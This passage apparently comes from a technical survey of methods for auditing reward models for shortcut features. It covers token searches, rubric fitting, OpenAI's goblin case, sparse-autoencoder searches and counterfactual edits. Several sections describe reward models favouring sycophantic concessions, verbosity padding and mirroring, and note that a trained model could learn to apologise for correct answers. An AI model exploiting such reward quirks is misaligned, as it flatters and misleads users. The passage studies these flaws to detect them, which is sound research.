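In their discussion, Ravuru and Srivastava attribute the largest odds ratio, 161, to apologetic refusals, but in their full list it belongs to refusals of prompts about personal information. Refusing such prompts may be what the benchmark is supposed to reward, in which case the pattern is part of the intended category and not a shortcut. The pipeline also accepts patterns that occur in as few as five examples, so a large odds ratio may rest on very little data.

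Mismatched parentheses look more like an unnatural category, since they seem to have nothing to do with good mathematics. But they may only indicate that an answer numbers its steps "1)" and "2)", which would make them a sign of a natural property. Ravuru and Srivastava attribute the Harry Potter pattern to noise from one topic. In the subset on precise instructions, none of their 95 candidates survived. The subset may have no surface shortcuts, or it may have some that their code could not express.

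Unlike a verbal description, code determines exactly which answers belong to a category. But it can't easily capture topic, style or meaning, and the candidates include only patterns that a language model would propose. In a run on a different dataset, proposing and checking patterns cost $2.42 of the full pipeline's $9.54.

The researchers did not test any reward model on RewardBench 2, so the odds ratios show which shortcuts would help a model pass the benchmark, but not whether any model uses them. Their main experiments tested two classifiers on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The pattern with the highest odds ratio (10.01) had no significant effect on either classifier, but that test used only 27 edited examples and could have missed a small effect.

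### Searching the scores

An auditor with access to a reward model's scores can try answers that no one has rated. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested ten open reward models, scoring every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to the one-word "greatest thing ever" prompt described earlier. The vocabularies had about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma. They included pieces of words, fragments of code, emojis and blank space, so the search covered answers that an auditor would never think to try.

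The highest-scoring tokens were mostly sensible, although one small Gemma model gave a high score to "sonder", a word coined in 2012. The lowest-scoring tokens were stranger, and for a model built on Llama 3.2 they included ".assertFalse" at −11.4, "homosexuals" at −11.3, "jihadists" at −11.1 and ".startswith" at −11.0.

Two fairly coherent features could produce this seemingly unnatural mix of code fragments and names for groups of people, because the list groups tokens only by score and separate features can lead to the same score. Code fragments may score low because they are bad answers to almost any question about the greatest thing ever. The researchers think that words for minority groups score low because they appear disproportionately often in unsafe or rejected training examples.

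Changing the prompt can help separate such features. When the researchers asked for the worst thing ever, words with negative meanings tended to score higher, but many other tokens scored badly on both prompts. The word "Jews" also appeared next to code fragments in some of the lowest-scoring short strings for both prompts. This suggests that the word itself lowers the score whatever the prompt, though the code fragments make it hard to tell how much the word contributes.

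More common words also tended to score higher. After the researchers controlled for whether a word was positive or negative, the effect was still significant in five of the ten models for the "greatest" prompt and in eight for the "worst" prompt. Word frequency is easy to define and measure, so this would be a natural shortcut.

Disagreements between reward models are another source of candidates. Christian and colleagues had the ten models rank several thousand people, things and ideas from Wikipedia, which internet users had also ranked by voting on pairs. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, averaged 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the human ranking. Ignoring ties, this means that two reward models put about 78% of pairs in the same order, and a reward model and the humans about 65% (the fraction is (1 + τ)/2). One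 model ranked "Sports bra" first, and another ranked the book title "Gödel, Escher, Bach" first. Models trained for the same purpose should agree about the intended category, so their disagreements are a good place to look for other things they learned. Some of the disagreement will come from differences in their training data, though.

At 1,000 scores per second, scoring 256,000 single tokens takes about four minutes, but scoring all 65.5 billion two-token answers would take about two years. For longer answers, the researchers used a search that repeatedly swaps tokens, guided by the gradient of the score. This requires access to the model's weights but no interpretation of its activations. On the small Gemma model, answers of two or three tokens scored above 9, while the best single token scored 4.6. The answers found were often ungrammatical and full of emojis, and a language model with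 a penalty for drifting from ordinary text might never write them.

One-word answers are also very unlike the answers people usually rate. They can't contain a false claim, an unhelpful explanation or a flattering opening sentence, so a search over them will miss any feature that responds to these.

OpenAI researchers have developed a method for complete answers. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, search for a rubric, a written list of grading criteria, that makes a language model judge answers as the reward model does. For a pair of answers, let p be the reward model's probability that the first is better and q the judge's probability when it follows the rubric. The method, called ARGO, looks for the rubric that minimises the average over all pairs of

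KL(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The value is zero when the two probabilities are equal. If the reward model gives 0.88 and the judge gives 0.73, the value is about 0.07. If the judge instead gives 0.27, which favors the other answer, the value rises to about 0.82.

A language model writes candidate rubrics, and the judge uses each one to compare a set of pairs. Reinforcement learning then makes the writer more likely to produce rubrics with high agreement, and its prompt is revised to include what worked in earlier attempts. The judge doesn't change.

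Sodhi and colleagues used ARGO on two reward models. One had learned from Population A, a general group similar to ChatGPT users, and the other from Population B, experts who knew more about OpenAI's policies. The rubric for Population A put relevance and concrete results above accuracy, and described such results as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also favoured accepting the user's premise over questioning it. The rubric for Population B favoured short, exact answers and refusals of under 60 words. The two groups saw different prompts and answers, so differences in taste don't fully explain these contrasts. A third reward model, for web pages, gave a higher score to a page with a better layout even though its buttons were broken.

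For Population A, rubrics trained to match the reward model reached about 76% accuracy on held-out pairs, while rubrics trained on the users' own choices reached about 64%. The researchers suggest that the reward model smooths out noise in the users' choices and so gives the rubrics a clearer target. They don't say whether they tested both kinds of rubric against the same labels. If they tested the second kind against the users' choices, noise in those choices would account for part of the gap.

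Sodhi and colleagues don't report how much compute ARGO uses, but it probably needs much more than the other searches. Training for Population B ran for about 1,000 steps, and the judge has to compare many pairs for every candidate rubric. ARGO also learns only one rubric for a whole domain, which can be too coarse if the reward model treats sales reports and legal documents differently.

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

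The goblin case shows how several simple searches can work together. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was too familiar in conversation, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but OpenAI did not find the increases alarming. A word count like this takes almost no effort, but it only covers words that someone suggests, and it doesn't show why their use has changed.

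The habit of mentioning goblins became more obvious with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI compared different parts of its traffic. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Its rate of mentions per response was therefore about 27 times the average across all ChatGPT responses.

- With the Nerdy setting, the number of mentions per response was 66.7 / 2.5 ≈ 26.7 times the overall average.
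- Elsewhere it was 33.3 / 97.5 ≈ 0.34 times the average.
- The rate with the Nerdy setting was therefore about 26.7 / 0.34 ≈ 78 times the rate elsewhere.

Such a large difference helped OpenAI decide where to look, but it doesn't prove that a reward was responsible. The Nerdy instructions were to use language playfully and enjoy the strangeness of the world, which could lead the model to mention some goblins without any special training. People who choose a nerdy personality may also ask more questions about fantasy games.

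OpenAI then used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. Comparing outputs within a task is useful because scores for different prompts have no common zero. The Nerdy reward signal stood out from the others in the audit, scoring the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. This figure does not measure how much higher the scores were.

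If goblins made no difference, about half of the datasets should show an increase. OpenAI did not publish the number of datasets, but the smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with an increase in 16 of them. Twenty-one tosses of a fair coin give 16 or more heads about 1.3% of the time, and the same percentage across more datasets would be even less likely to occur by chance. This assumes that the datasets were independent, which they may not have been.

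The result is good evidence that the reward favoured outputs that mention goblins, but weaker evidence that the word itself raised the score. Those outputs may be more playful in other ways, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. To separate the effect of the word from the effect of playfulness, an auditor would have to change only the mention of goblins in an answer and compare the scores.

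The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet the habit also appeared without them. OpenAI tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in each. It concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training, and that reusing the model's own outputs as training examples could reinforce it. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. That model never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. An auditor who starts from a language model's odd behaviour may therefore see it in settings where the reward that caused it never applied.

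Further investigation added raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons to the list of overused words. Goblins, gremlins, trolls and ogres come from folklore, but raccoons and pigeons are real animals. "Small creatures that cause trouble" covers most of them but not ogres, which are large. It would also cover rats and wasps, which OpenAI does not mention. One possible explanation is that the reward had learned an unnatural category with these six members.

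The evidence does not show where the boundary of the reward's category lies. OpenAI reported the comparison of rewards only for "goblin" and "gremlin", and the other four words are on the list because the language model overused them. The reward might have favoured whimsical comparisons of every kind, while the language model happened to use mostly a few animals and monsters. OpenAI also found that the model's uses of "frog" mostly made sense in context, but the reward may still have favoured frogs. Finding the boundary would require comparing scores for frogs, rats and wasps in the same way as for goblins.

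### Why descriptions in words favour natural categories

Several of these methods output a phrase or a rubric in ordinary language. Ordinary language has short names mostly for natural categories, so these methods are likely to describe an unnatural category as the nearest natural one.

Suppose a reward model has learned the earlier category, which adds inaccurate recipes to the accurate answers and leaves out accurate letters of complaint. Suppose too that half of all answers are accurate, and that recipes and letters of complaint each make up 5% of answers and are accurate half the time. The description "accurate" then misclassifies the inaccurate recipes and the accurate letters, which are each 2.5% of answers. It correctly classifies the other 95%, so it would be an excellent description by most tests. Inaccurate recipes make up 5% of the category, so someone who looked at five random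 answers from it would have a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of seeing none.

Movva and colleagues' test of descriptions is much easier to pass than that. With 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 latents, a correlation of about 0.18 is statistically significant, so a description can pass while accounting for only about 3% of the variation in the latent (0.18² ≈ 0.03). Many of their descriptions may fit far better, but passing the test does not show that they do. The researchers treat the descriptions as a starting point and recommend reading examples across a latent's whole range.

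Movva and colleagues discard every latent whose description fails. This makes sense for explaining a dataset to people, but an auditor looking for unnatural categories would want to see the latents that nobody can describe. Three outside researchers rated all 47 of the features they examined as interpretable, which is less surprising because the latents that couldn't be described had already been removed. Movva and colleagues also chose a small dictionary partly because larger ones produced less interpretable features. An auditor who uses their method should keep the rejected latents and read the pairs that activate them. Some will be failures of the autoencoder or of the model that wrote the description.

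ARGO has a similar bias because the judge must be able to apply the rubric. Early rubrics for Population B contained many special rules, such as a cap on the overall score of any answer with an invented citation. Later rubrics dropped most of these rules and matched the reward model better. The reward model may have had no such exceptions, or the judge may have applied them badly. Sodhi and colleagues describe the early rules as easy to misapply. If the judge did misapply them, a simple rubric could score higher than a more faithful one, and the search would discard the exceptions that make a category unnatural.

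If a rubric agrees with the reward model on 76% of pairs, an unnatural category might account for some of the other 24%, but the judge may also misread an answer or change its verdict from one run to the next. When the reward model scores two answers almost equally, its preference between them is close to arbitrary, but a mismatch still counts as a full error in the accuracy score.

Label noise also makes it harder for an auditor to interpret disagreements between reward scores and human choices. In 26% of pairs, the reward model in Revel and colleagues scored the answer that people had rejected higher than the one they chose. They compared this model with an earlier version that had not been trained on the dataset. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice on 86% of the pairs where both versions did, but on only 34% of the pairs where both versions disagreed with it. GPT-4 Turbo and the reward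 models could share a mistake, but Revel and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to ambiguous or noisy entries in the data.

An auditor can narrow down the unexplained pairs by keeping only those where the reward model has a clear preference and the judge gives the same verdict on repeated runs, with the answers in either order, and then check whether the remaining mismatches cluster. In the example with recipes and letters, a judge who uses the rubric "accurate" and makes random mistakes on 10% of answers would disagree with the reward model on 14% of answers overall. Sorting the answers by type would make the cluster easy to see, because the rate would be 50% among recipes and letters and 10% elsewhere. But if the exceptions don't follow any property the auditor has recorded, the mismatches will look the same as noise.

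## Finding candidates inside the network

Exceptions that look like noise in the scores may be easier to find in the activations. If a network scores inaccurate recipes differently from other inaccurate answers, some internal difference must cause that. A sparse autoencoder can suggest candidates for this difference without anyone having to name them first. However, its dictionary usually has tens of thousands of latents, most with almost no effect on the reward, so the auditor has to find the few that matter before studying any closely.

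### How the search works

The auditor first chooses which layers to search. Early layers contain less of the information that determines the reward score. Zhang and colleagues built reward models that compute this score from the latents at one layer and discard every layer above it. On RewardBench 2, the versions built from a small Llama model scored 36.2 at layer 7, 62.5 at layer 14, 64.2 at layer 21, and 62.9 at layer 28, the last layer.

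Autoencoders tend to fit late layers less well, though. In one small language model, Marks and colleagues found an average reconstruction error of 0.023 in the lowest layers and 0.053 in the layers that changed most during training on feedback, which were mostly late ones. A layer between halfway and three-quarters of the way up is a reasonable compromise. Searching several layers is safer, because a feature may not exist yet at one layer and may already have merged with others at the next.

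The auditor then trains an autoencoder on the activations from each chosen layer. Its dictionary can cover only what occurs in the training text, so the text should include answers like those in the preference data. Training on every token tends to produce many latents for particular words and punctuation marks. Zhang and colleagues used only the last token of each sentence, to capture the meaning of the whole sentence. Their reward model scored 73.6 this way and 71.5 with every token. An auditor who uses only these tokens could miss a feature that responds to a slash in the middle of a web address.

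Next, the auditor selects pairs of answers on which to measure the latents. Pairs with a large score difference are good for finding latents with large effects. The auditor should also include pairs in which the reward model scores the answer that people rejected much higher than the one they chose, because a mistaken category is more likely to show up there.

To rank the latents, the auditor estimates how much each one contributes to the score. Let zᵢ be the strength of latent i at one token, and let dᵢ be its direction in the decoder. Removing the latent subtracts zᵢdᵢ from the activation h. If g is the gradient of the reward r with respect to h, the estimated contribution of the latent is

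effectᵢ ≈ zᵢ × ∂r/∂zᵢ = zᵢ × (dᵢ · g).

For example, a latent with a strength of 50 and a gradient of −0.02 has an estimated effect of −1, so removing it should raise the score by about one point. This method, called attribution patching, is fast because running the network once forwards and once backwards gives the gradient at every token, and therefore an estimate for every latent. Removing 32,000 latents one at a time would require 32,000 runs for each batch of answers.

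The estimate is exact only if the reward changes linearly as the latent goes from its current strength to zero. Suppose a latent's penalty grows to 2 points as its strength rises from 0 to 1, then stays there. At a strength of 3, the gradient is zero, so the estimated effect is zero, but removing the latent would raise the reward by 2 points.

One remedy is integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at several points between zero and the current strength. With points at 0.375, 1.125, 1.875 and 2.625, the penalty is still growing only at the first, where the gradient is −2. The gradient is zero at the other three, so the average is −0.5 and the estimated effect is 3 × −0.5 = −1.5. That is still too small, but large enough to put the latent on a shortlist.

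Averaging doesn't help if two latents duplicate each other. Suppose the same penalty depends on the sum of two latents, each with a strength of 1. Removing either one leaves a sum of 1, so the penalty stays at 2 points, and the estimated effect of each latent is also zero. Only removing both raises the score. An auditor should therefore also try removing groups of latents, especially those that have similar directions or are often active together.

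The estimates are approximate, so the auditor removes the highest-ranked latents one at a time and runs the rest of the network to get each new score. This ablation corrects any effects that the estimates exaggerated, but it can't recover a latent that they ranked too low to be tested.

Finally, the auditor reads the answers whose scores changed most when the latent was removed. The auditor also reads some answers on which the latent is only weakly active, because a latent's strongest examples can look like a single, clear category even when the rest are a mixture.

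### An early search of a reward model

Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, followed this procedure on an open reward model with about 7 billion parameters, trained on HH-RLHF. They trained six autoencoders, each with about 32,000 latents, on layers 2, 8, 12, 14, 16 and 20. From roughly 155,000 pairs of answers, they kept the 2,000 with the largest difference in score between the chosen and rejected answers. They then used attribution patching with four steps of integrated gradients to pick the 300 most important latents, and tested these by removing them one at a time, which takes about a hundredth of the work of testing all 32,000.

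Some of the highest-ranked latents were active on almost every text, which made them useless for explaining particular scores. The researchers chose latents that looked interesting from the rest and wrote short answers to test what each one did.

| What the latents responded to | Effect on the score | Result of removing them |
|---|---|---|
| "know" after "I don't" | Lower | The score rose, but part of the gap remained |
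| Text repeated from earlier in the conversation | Lower | Removing two latents closed most of the gap |
| Parts of web addresses | Lower | A gap remained after removing five latents |
| "Thank you" and "No problem!" | Higher | The score fell, but rarely to its original level |
| "You're right" and "I stand corrected" | Higher | The score fell, but part of the gain remained |

In one pair from the dataset, the answer people preferred contained "I don't know", and removing the latent for that phrase raised the answer's score from 4.79 to 6.02. The researchers also wrote a test in which "I don't know" was the intended reply. It scored −7.19, lower than both the irrelevant statement that Paris is the capital of France and a "yo mama" joke.

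By contrast, an answer scored much higher if it added that the user was right and the assistant was wrong. This happened with questions about the capital of France, the author of *Huckleberry Finn*, the largest mammal and the number of planets. A language model trained against this reward model could learn to apologise for correct answers.

Repeated text shows why it can help to remove latents in groups. One latent responded to the repetition and another to the punctuation after it. Their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.14, where 1 means parallel and 0 means perpendicular. This is low, but about nine times the typical value of around 0.016 for two random directions in a space of about 4,000 dimensions. Across five questions and four wordings, removing both latents had a large effect on exact repeats, a small one on paraphrases and none on unrelated answers.

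All of these categories have ordinary names, and most look like natural shortcuts. The latents the researchers couldn't explain are more promising candidates for an unnatural category. Several seemed to respond to the names of films and celebrities, but the researchers couldn't use such names to change an answer's score in the expected way. Riggs later suggested that these latents belonged to a group that responds to items in a list, but he had not tested this. If he is right, the category may be natural, and the films and celebrities just happened to be the items listed. Otherwise, the latents may respond to a mixture that includes some names and leaves out others.

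The gaps that remained after ablation have several possible explanations. The autoencoder doesn't reconstruct activations perfectly, so part of the effect may come from what it leaves out. Other latents may duplicate the ones removed. Information may also have reached later tokens through an earlier layer, where removing the latent has no effect. Finally, the test answers sometimes differed in more than one way, and adding punctuation, for example, raised the score by itself.

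The autoencoders for later layers were worse, and their latents were harder to interpret. In layer 20, the reconstructed activations pointed in nearly the right direction but missed much of the variation between activations. This can happen if all the activations share one large component, because reconstructing that component alone gets the direction nearly right. The researchers suggested that activations in the late layers of a reward model may not be sums of a few features, which would make a sparse autoencoder the wrong tool for them.

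The search covered little more than 1% of the dataset, and the test prompts were all under 100 tokens. The reward model was also weak, scoring chosen answers only 1.36 points higher on average than rejected ones in its own training pairs. The study is still good evidence that the procedure can find features with large effects, but newer reward models may well have different features.

### The penalty for web addresses

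The latents for web addresses are a useful case because we can check how well a penalty fits the feedback. In a comment on Riggs and Brinkmann's post, nostalgebraist, who writes about language models, counted how often certain strings appeared in only one answer of a pair in the HH-RLHF training data.

| String | Only in the rejected answer | Only in the preferred answer | Pairs in which a penalty is right |
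|---|---|---|---|
| "https://" | 940 | 199 | 83% |
| "I don't know" | 230 | 165 | 58% |

These counts also imply how large each penalty should be. If a reward model had no other information about the answers, its training loss would be lowest when its predicted probability matched the observed frequency. The ideal penalty would then be log(940/199) ≈ 1.55 points for a web address and log(230/165) ≈ 0.33 points for "I don't know".

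In the pair described above, the latent for "I don't know" lowered the score of the answer people had preferred by 1.23 points, almost four times the ideal penalty. However, the researchers showed this pair because the latent had an especially large effect on it, so the average penalty may be much smaller. A reward model also has other information, which can make the ideal penalty for a phrase larger or smaller than the counts suggest.

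Learning when a web address is acceptable would barely lower a reward model's training loss. The penalty is wrong for 199 of the 160,000 pairs in the dataset, or about 0.12%. A model could get all of them wrong and still have almost the same accuracy.

The URL latents responded to different pieces of text, such as "://" after "https" and a slash after ".com". They pointed in similar directions, and all lowered the score. The simplest explanation is that the reward model has a single feature for web addresses, which the autoencoder divided among several latents. In that case the category is natural, because you can infer a good deal about an answer if you know it contains a web address. For example, it probably refers to a source or recommends a website.

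The penalty might instead depend on the slash itself. If it also applied to file paths, dates such as 3/4 and the phrase "and/or", the category would be much less natural. An auditor could test this by scoring answers that contain each of these strings against answers that say the same thing without a slash.

Even a natural category, such as web addresses, may not be the intended one. People may have rejected answers because the links were invented, or because the assistant gave a link instead of answering the question. A penalty for every link would fit most of those choices but would also lower the score of an answer that cites a real, useful page.

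The commenter suggested examining pairs like the 199 in which the penalty favours the wrong response. If the reward model gets these pairs wrong, its rule is probably as crude as it looks. If it gets them right while the URL latents are still active, other features must be outweighing the penalty. If the latents are inactive on these pairs, their category is narrower than "contains a web address", and the auditor should check what the exceptions have in common. Exceptions that all cite a government website would suggest a sensible distinction. If they have nothing in common, the model may have memorised them, which would make the category unnatural.

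### Looking for the feedback in the trained language model

An auditor can also search the language model trained with the feedback. Marks and colleagues introduced the term "learned feedback patterns" for the changes in a language model's activations that make its outputs do better under the feedback. To measure how far these patterns diverge from the feedback, they needed a case in which they knew the feedback exactly.

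They used VADER, a list of words that people had rated from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). The reward for a passage was the sum of its words' ratings divided by 5, capped at −10 and 10. VADER rates "great" at 3.1 and "bad" at −2.5, so a passage with both words and no others from the list would get a reward of (3.1 − 2.5) / 5 = 0.12.

The researchers trained three small language models to write high-reward continuations of film reviews. They then trained autoencoders on the five layers whose weights had changed most. To estimate the feedback implicit in the latents, they compared sentences such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". They assigned "great" a positive value equal to the distance between its activations and those for "okay", and "awful" a negative value based on its distance from "okay". They trained a linear probe to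 predict these values from the latents and compared its predictions with the VADER ratings.

The probe predicted the right sign for 76% to 82% of positive words and 84% to 92% of negative ones, but the order of its predictions was close to random. Kendall's τ ranged from 0.023 to 0.093 across the three models, and even the highest value means that the probe put only about 55% of word pairs in the right order. For one model, the probe gave "precious" a value of −0.81, although VADER rates the word at 2.7.

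This divergence could mean that the language model had learned the wrong value for "precious", or only that the probe had estimated it badly. Errors were larger for words the model rarely wrote, which the researchers take as an indication that it had not learned the feedback for those words. The correct signs are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers chose each distance's sign based on whether the word was positive or negative. The probe therefore shows that the activations separate positive words from negative ones, which might have been true before the model received any feedback.

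Marks and colleagues also trained probes on models that had learned from HH-RLHF or from a dataset that rewards toxic answers, and the probes reached at least 99.8% accuracy. But the labels came from contrasts between rewritten texts, so this accuracy doesn't measure how well the probes would predict people's choices.

As a further check, GPT-4 judged which latents were relevant to writing positive reviews. These latents were active in 14% to 20% of inputs with strongly positive predictions, compared with 4% to 9% for the average latent. Removing them lowered the average reward from 2.07 to 1.96 in one model and from 1.95 to 1.69 in another, and made no difference in the third. To interpret such small changes, an auditor would need to know how much removing the same number of random latents changes the reward.

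### SAFER and SARM

More recent studies have applied autoencoders to reward models built on Llama 3. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs of answers from safety datasets. They ranked latents by how differently they responded to chosen and rejected answers. If aᵢ is the total strength of latent i over all the chosen answers, and bᵢ is its total strength over all the rejected ones, its score is

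sᵢ = (aᵢ − bᵢ) / (aᵢ + bᵢ + C),

where C is the average of a + b over all latents. Suppose C is 100. A latent with totals of 300 and 100 scores 200/500 = 0.4, while one with totals of 3 and 1 scores only 2/104 ≈ 0.02, even though both are three times as strong in the chosen answers. The constant keeps flukes off the list, but it also pushes down latents for rare categories. And because the formula doesn't use the reward, it will miss a latent that has a large effect on the reward but is equally active in chosen and rejected answers.

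GPT-4o then rated the highest-ranked latents from 1 to 5 for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept only the 32 rated 5. To test these, they found the pairs in which the chosen answer was much safer than the rejected one according to the latents. They reversed the human choice in those pairs and trained a new reward model on the altered data. The table gives the results for the smaller model after reversing 5% of the pairs.

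| Pairs reversed | Safety score | Chat score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| Random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| Largest difference in reward | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| Selected with the safety latents | 71.8 | 91.3 |

When the researchers used the latents to select 0.5% of the pairs, or about 510, and reversed them, the safety score fell to 83.1. The latents are therefore good at finding the pairs from which a reward model learns about safety. The evidence that they help remove bad data is weaker. Dropping the 4% of pairs with the lowest safety scores raised the smaller model's score from 92.3 to 94.2, but reversing 0.5% of pairs at random also raised it, to 93.2.

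These experiments don't show that the reward model itself relies on the latents. Shi and colleagues tested this on a small scale for one latent, which responds to refusals and to text that discourages violence. Multiplying its strength by five raised the scores of chosen answers by an average of 1.04 points in 20 safety pairs, but by only 0.02 in 20 ordinary chat pairs.

Zhang and colleagues built a reward model, SARM, whose score is a weighted sum of latents. The gradient for latent i is therefore always its weight wᵢ, and the product wᵢzᵢ is its exact contribution to the score. When the researchers increased the weight of a safety latent, the scores of good answers to safety prompts rose and other scores barely changed. The design doesn't seem to make SARM less accurate. A version with 4.3 billion parameters scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a conventional reward model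 with 7.5 billion parameters.

SARM builds a new reward model, though, rather than auditing an existing one. Even if an auditor trained a SARM on the same preference data as the model under investigation, the two might learn different categories. Knowing a latent's exact contribution also doesn't establish what its category is.

### How filtering by description hides unnatural categories

SAFER's relevance ratings, like Movva and colleagues' test of descriptions, can discard the latents that an auditor of unnatural categories needs to see. Shi and colleagues write that their rating step "filters out spurious patterns that are unrelated to safety" and that these patterns may still distinguish chosen from rejected answers. If their reward model had a latent for goblins, GPT-4o would presumably have rated its relevance to safety as 1, and the latent would have disappeared from the analysis however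 much it affected the score.

Filtering can also make a network's categories look more natural than they are. Suppose 300 latents have a large effect on the reward, and 30 of them have unnatural categories. If a language model approves 60% of the natural latents and 5% of the unnatural ones, about 162 natural latents and one or two unnatural ones will remain. The share of unnatural latents falls from 10% to about 1%, so an auditor who examines only the remaining latents will probably conclude that the reward model has almost no unnatural categories.

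Passing the relevance filter doesn't guarantee that a latent's description is right. The highest-ranked latent in SAFER had a score of 0.59, so it was at least 3.9 times as strong in chosen answers as in rejected ones. Yet GPT-4o described it as responding to content that promotes harmful or discriminatory material, which people should have rejected. The latent may instead respond to the subject of harm, including refusals that mention it. Conversely, SAFER lists another latent as unsafe, but GPT-4o's explanation describes text that encourages respect, consent and safety. A relevance rating can confirm that a latent is related to safety, but it doesn't show which answers belong to the latent's category.

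The choice of texts used to describe a latent can also make the description misleading. In a related experiment by Marks and colleagues, GPT-4 described 21 of 50 latents in a language model as detecting opinions or reviews about films. But all the texts were film reviews, so a latent for criticism of any kind would have looked like a latent for criticism of films. In a separate check, two of the researchers tried to pick each latent's description from four options. They chose GPT-4's description about 70% of the time and decided that none of the four fitted about 20% of the time.

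Vague descriptions deserve particular attention because they may cover an arbitrary mixture. GPT-4o labelled one SARM latent "General advice" and reported a consistent pattern of "diverse contexts related to technology, science, and general advice". Its examples include a comparison of two science books, a recommendation to combine several proxy sources, and the sentence about reusable code that also activated the latent for calculations and programming. The "General advice" latent has more than twice the weight of another latent, "Guidance and support", although its effect on a score also depends on how strongly it is active.

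An auditor should therefore rank latents by their measured effect on the reward before asking a language model to describe any of them. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the consistency of each latent's examples from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (a clear pattern with no exceptions). An auditor looking for unnatural categories can use such ratings in reverse, starting with latents that have a large effect and a low rating.

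## Testing whether the reward depends on the feature, and removing it

In the goblin case, comparing scores could not show whether they rose because of the word itself or only because of the playfulness that came with it. The same doubt applies to any property that correlates with high scores.

To test whether the reward depends on a feature, an auditor can change either the text of an answer or the activations inside the network. Editing the text produces answers that a language model could write, but the auditor has to be able to say what to change. An auditor who edits activations needs only a direction in activation space, so this method also works for a category that has no name, but it can put the network in a state that no real text would produce.

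### Changing the text

A counterfactual edit rewrites an answer to change one property and leave the others alone. The auditor removes the property from answers that have it, adds it to answers that lack it, and checks that each rewrite changed only that property. The reward model then scores the original and the rewrite as answers to the same prompt, and the auditor averages the differences in score.

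Find-and-replace is enough for some candidate features, such as a single word or a slash. Most properties need a language model to rewrite the text, and its edits usually change more than one thing. When it removes an apology, it may also correct the spelling and grammar. If those changes also affect the reward, the difference in score combines their effect with the effect of the apology.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting twice. Let Re(y, 1) be a rewrite of answer y with the property, and Re(y, 0) a rewrite without it. For an answer that has the property, the estimated effect is

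r(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(Re(y, 0)),

and for an answer that lacks it, the estimated effect is

r(Re(y, 1)) − r(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)).

The average over all answers estimates the property's average effect. Each formula uses two scores, both from rewritten text rather than the original answer, so any side effect present in both cancels out.

Suppose an apology raises the score by 0.5, and the tidying that comes with a rewrite raises it by 0.8.

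| Version of the answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Original, with an apology | 3.0 |
| Rewritten without the apology | 3.0 − 0.5 + 0.8 = 3.3 |
| Rewritten again with an apology | 3.3 + 0.5 = 3.8 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of 3.0 − 3.3 = −0.3, so the apology seems to lower the score. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, 0.5.

If an answer without an apology has a reward of 2.0, and adding an apology while tidying the text raises it to 3.3, the estimated effect from a single rewrite is 1.3. The errors from adding and removing apologies would cancel if half of the answers originally contained one. If only 20% did, the average estimate from single rewrites would be 0.2 × (−0.3) + 0.8 × 1.3 = 0.98, almost twice the true effect of 0.5.

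Double rewriting works only to the extent that both rewrites have the same side effects. If the second pass tidied the text further and added another 0.2 points, the estimate in the table would be 0.7. The method also can't separate the effects of properties that always change together. Deleting an apology shortens an answer and restoring it lengthens the answer, so the estimate includes any effect of that difference in length.

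### Adding and removing a proposed behaviour

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model to propose what a reward model responds to. The explainer reads a prompt and two answers with different scores, and suggests behaviours that might explain the difference, such as answering directly before giving context. To test each proposal, another language model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The proposal passes if adding the behaviour raises the score and removing it lowers the score. The researchers then trained the explainer to favour proposals that had passed.

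Requiring both results protects against a rewriter that improves every response it edits, because its edits would raise the score even when they removed the behaviour. On 300 new pairs for each of three reward models, 41% to 48% of the best explainers' proposals passed in both directions, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o without this training and 19% to 23% for a method that chose from a fixed list of attributes.

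A change of any size in the right direction counts as a success. If edits moved the score up or down at random, about a quarter of proposals would pass both tests. Passing is therefore modest evidence about a single proposal, and an auditor should also look at the size of the change.

Some of the published edits show how hard it is to change only one thing. One proposal was that the reward model gives higher scores to answers that ask the user which type of wave they mean. The rewriter replaced an irrelevant question about water waves on the moon with this request, and the score rose by 2.47 points. Removing a similar request from a good answer lowered its score by only 0.31, so much of the 2.47-point rise may come from removing the moon question. Two language models had rated a sample of such rewrites above 9 out of 10 on average for changing only what they should.

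He and colleagues also looked for undesirable behaviours in RM-Mistral-7B, an open reward model. From 50 pairs, they kept the proposals that passed both tests on pairs where the reward model disagreed with the human choice. GPT-5.5 merged and filtered these into six mechanisms. The table shows how each one could change the answer "You can expect around 70% accuracy".

| Mechanism | Change to the answer |
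|---|---|
| Verbosity padding | Gives the same estimate again in a second sentence |
| Polished prestige style | "Anticipate" replaces "expect", and "approximately" replaces "around" |
| Contextual mirroring | Begins by repeating the earlier accuracy that the user mentioned |
| Scope broadening | Adds a remark about precision and recall |
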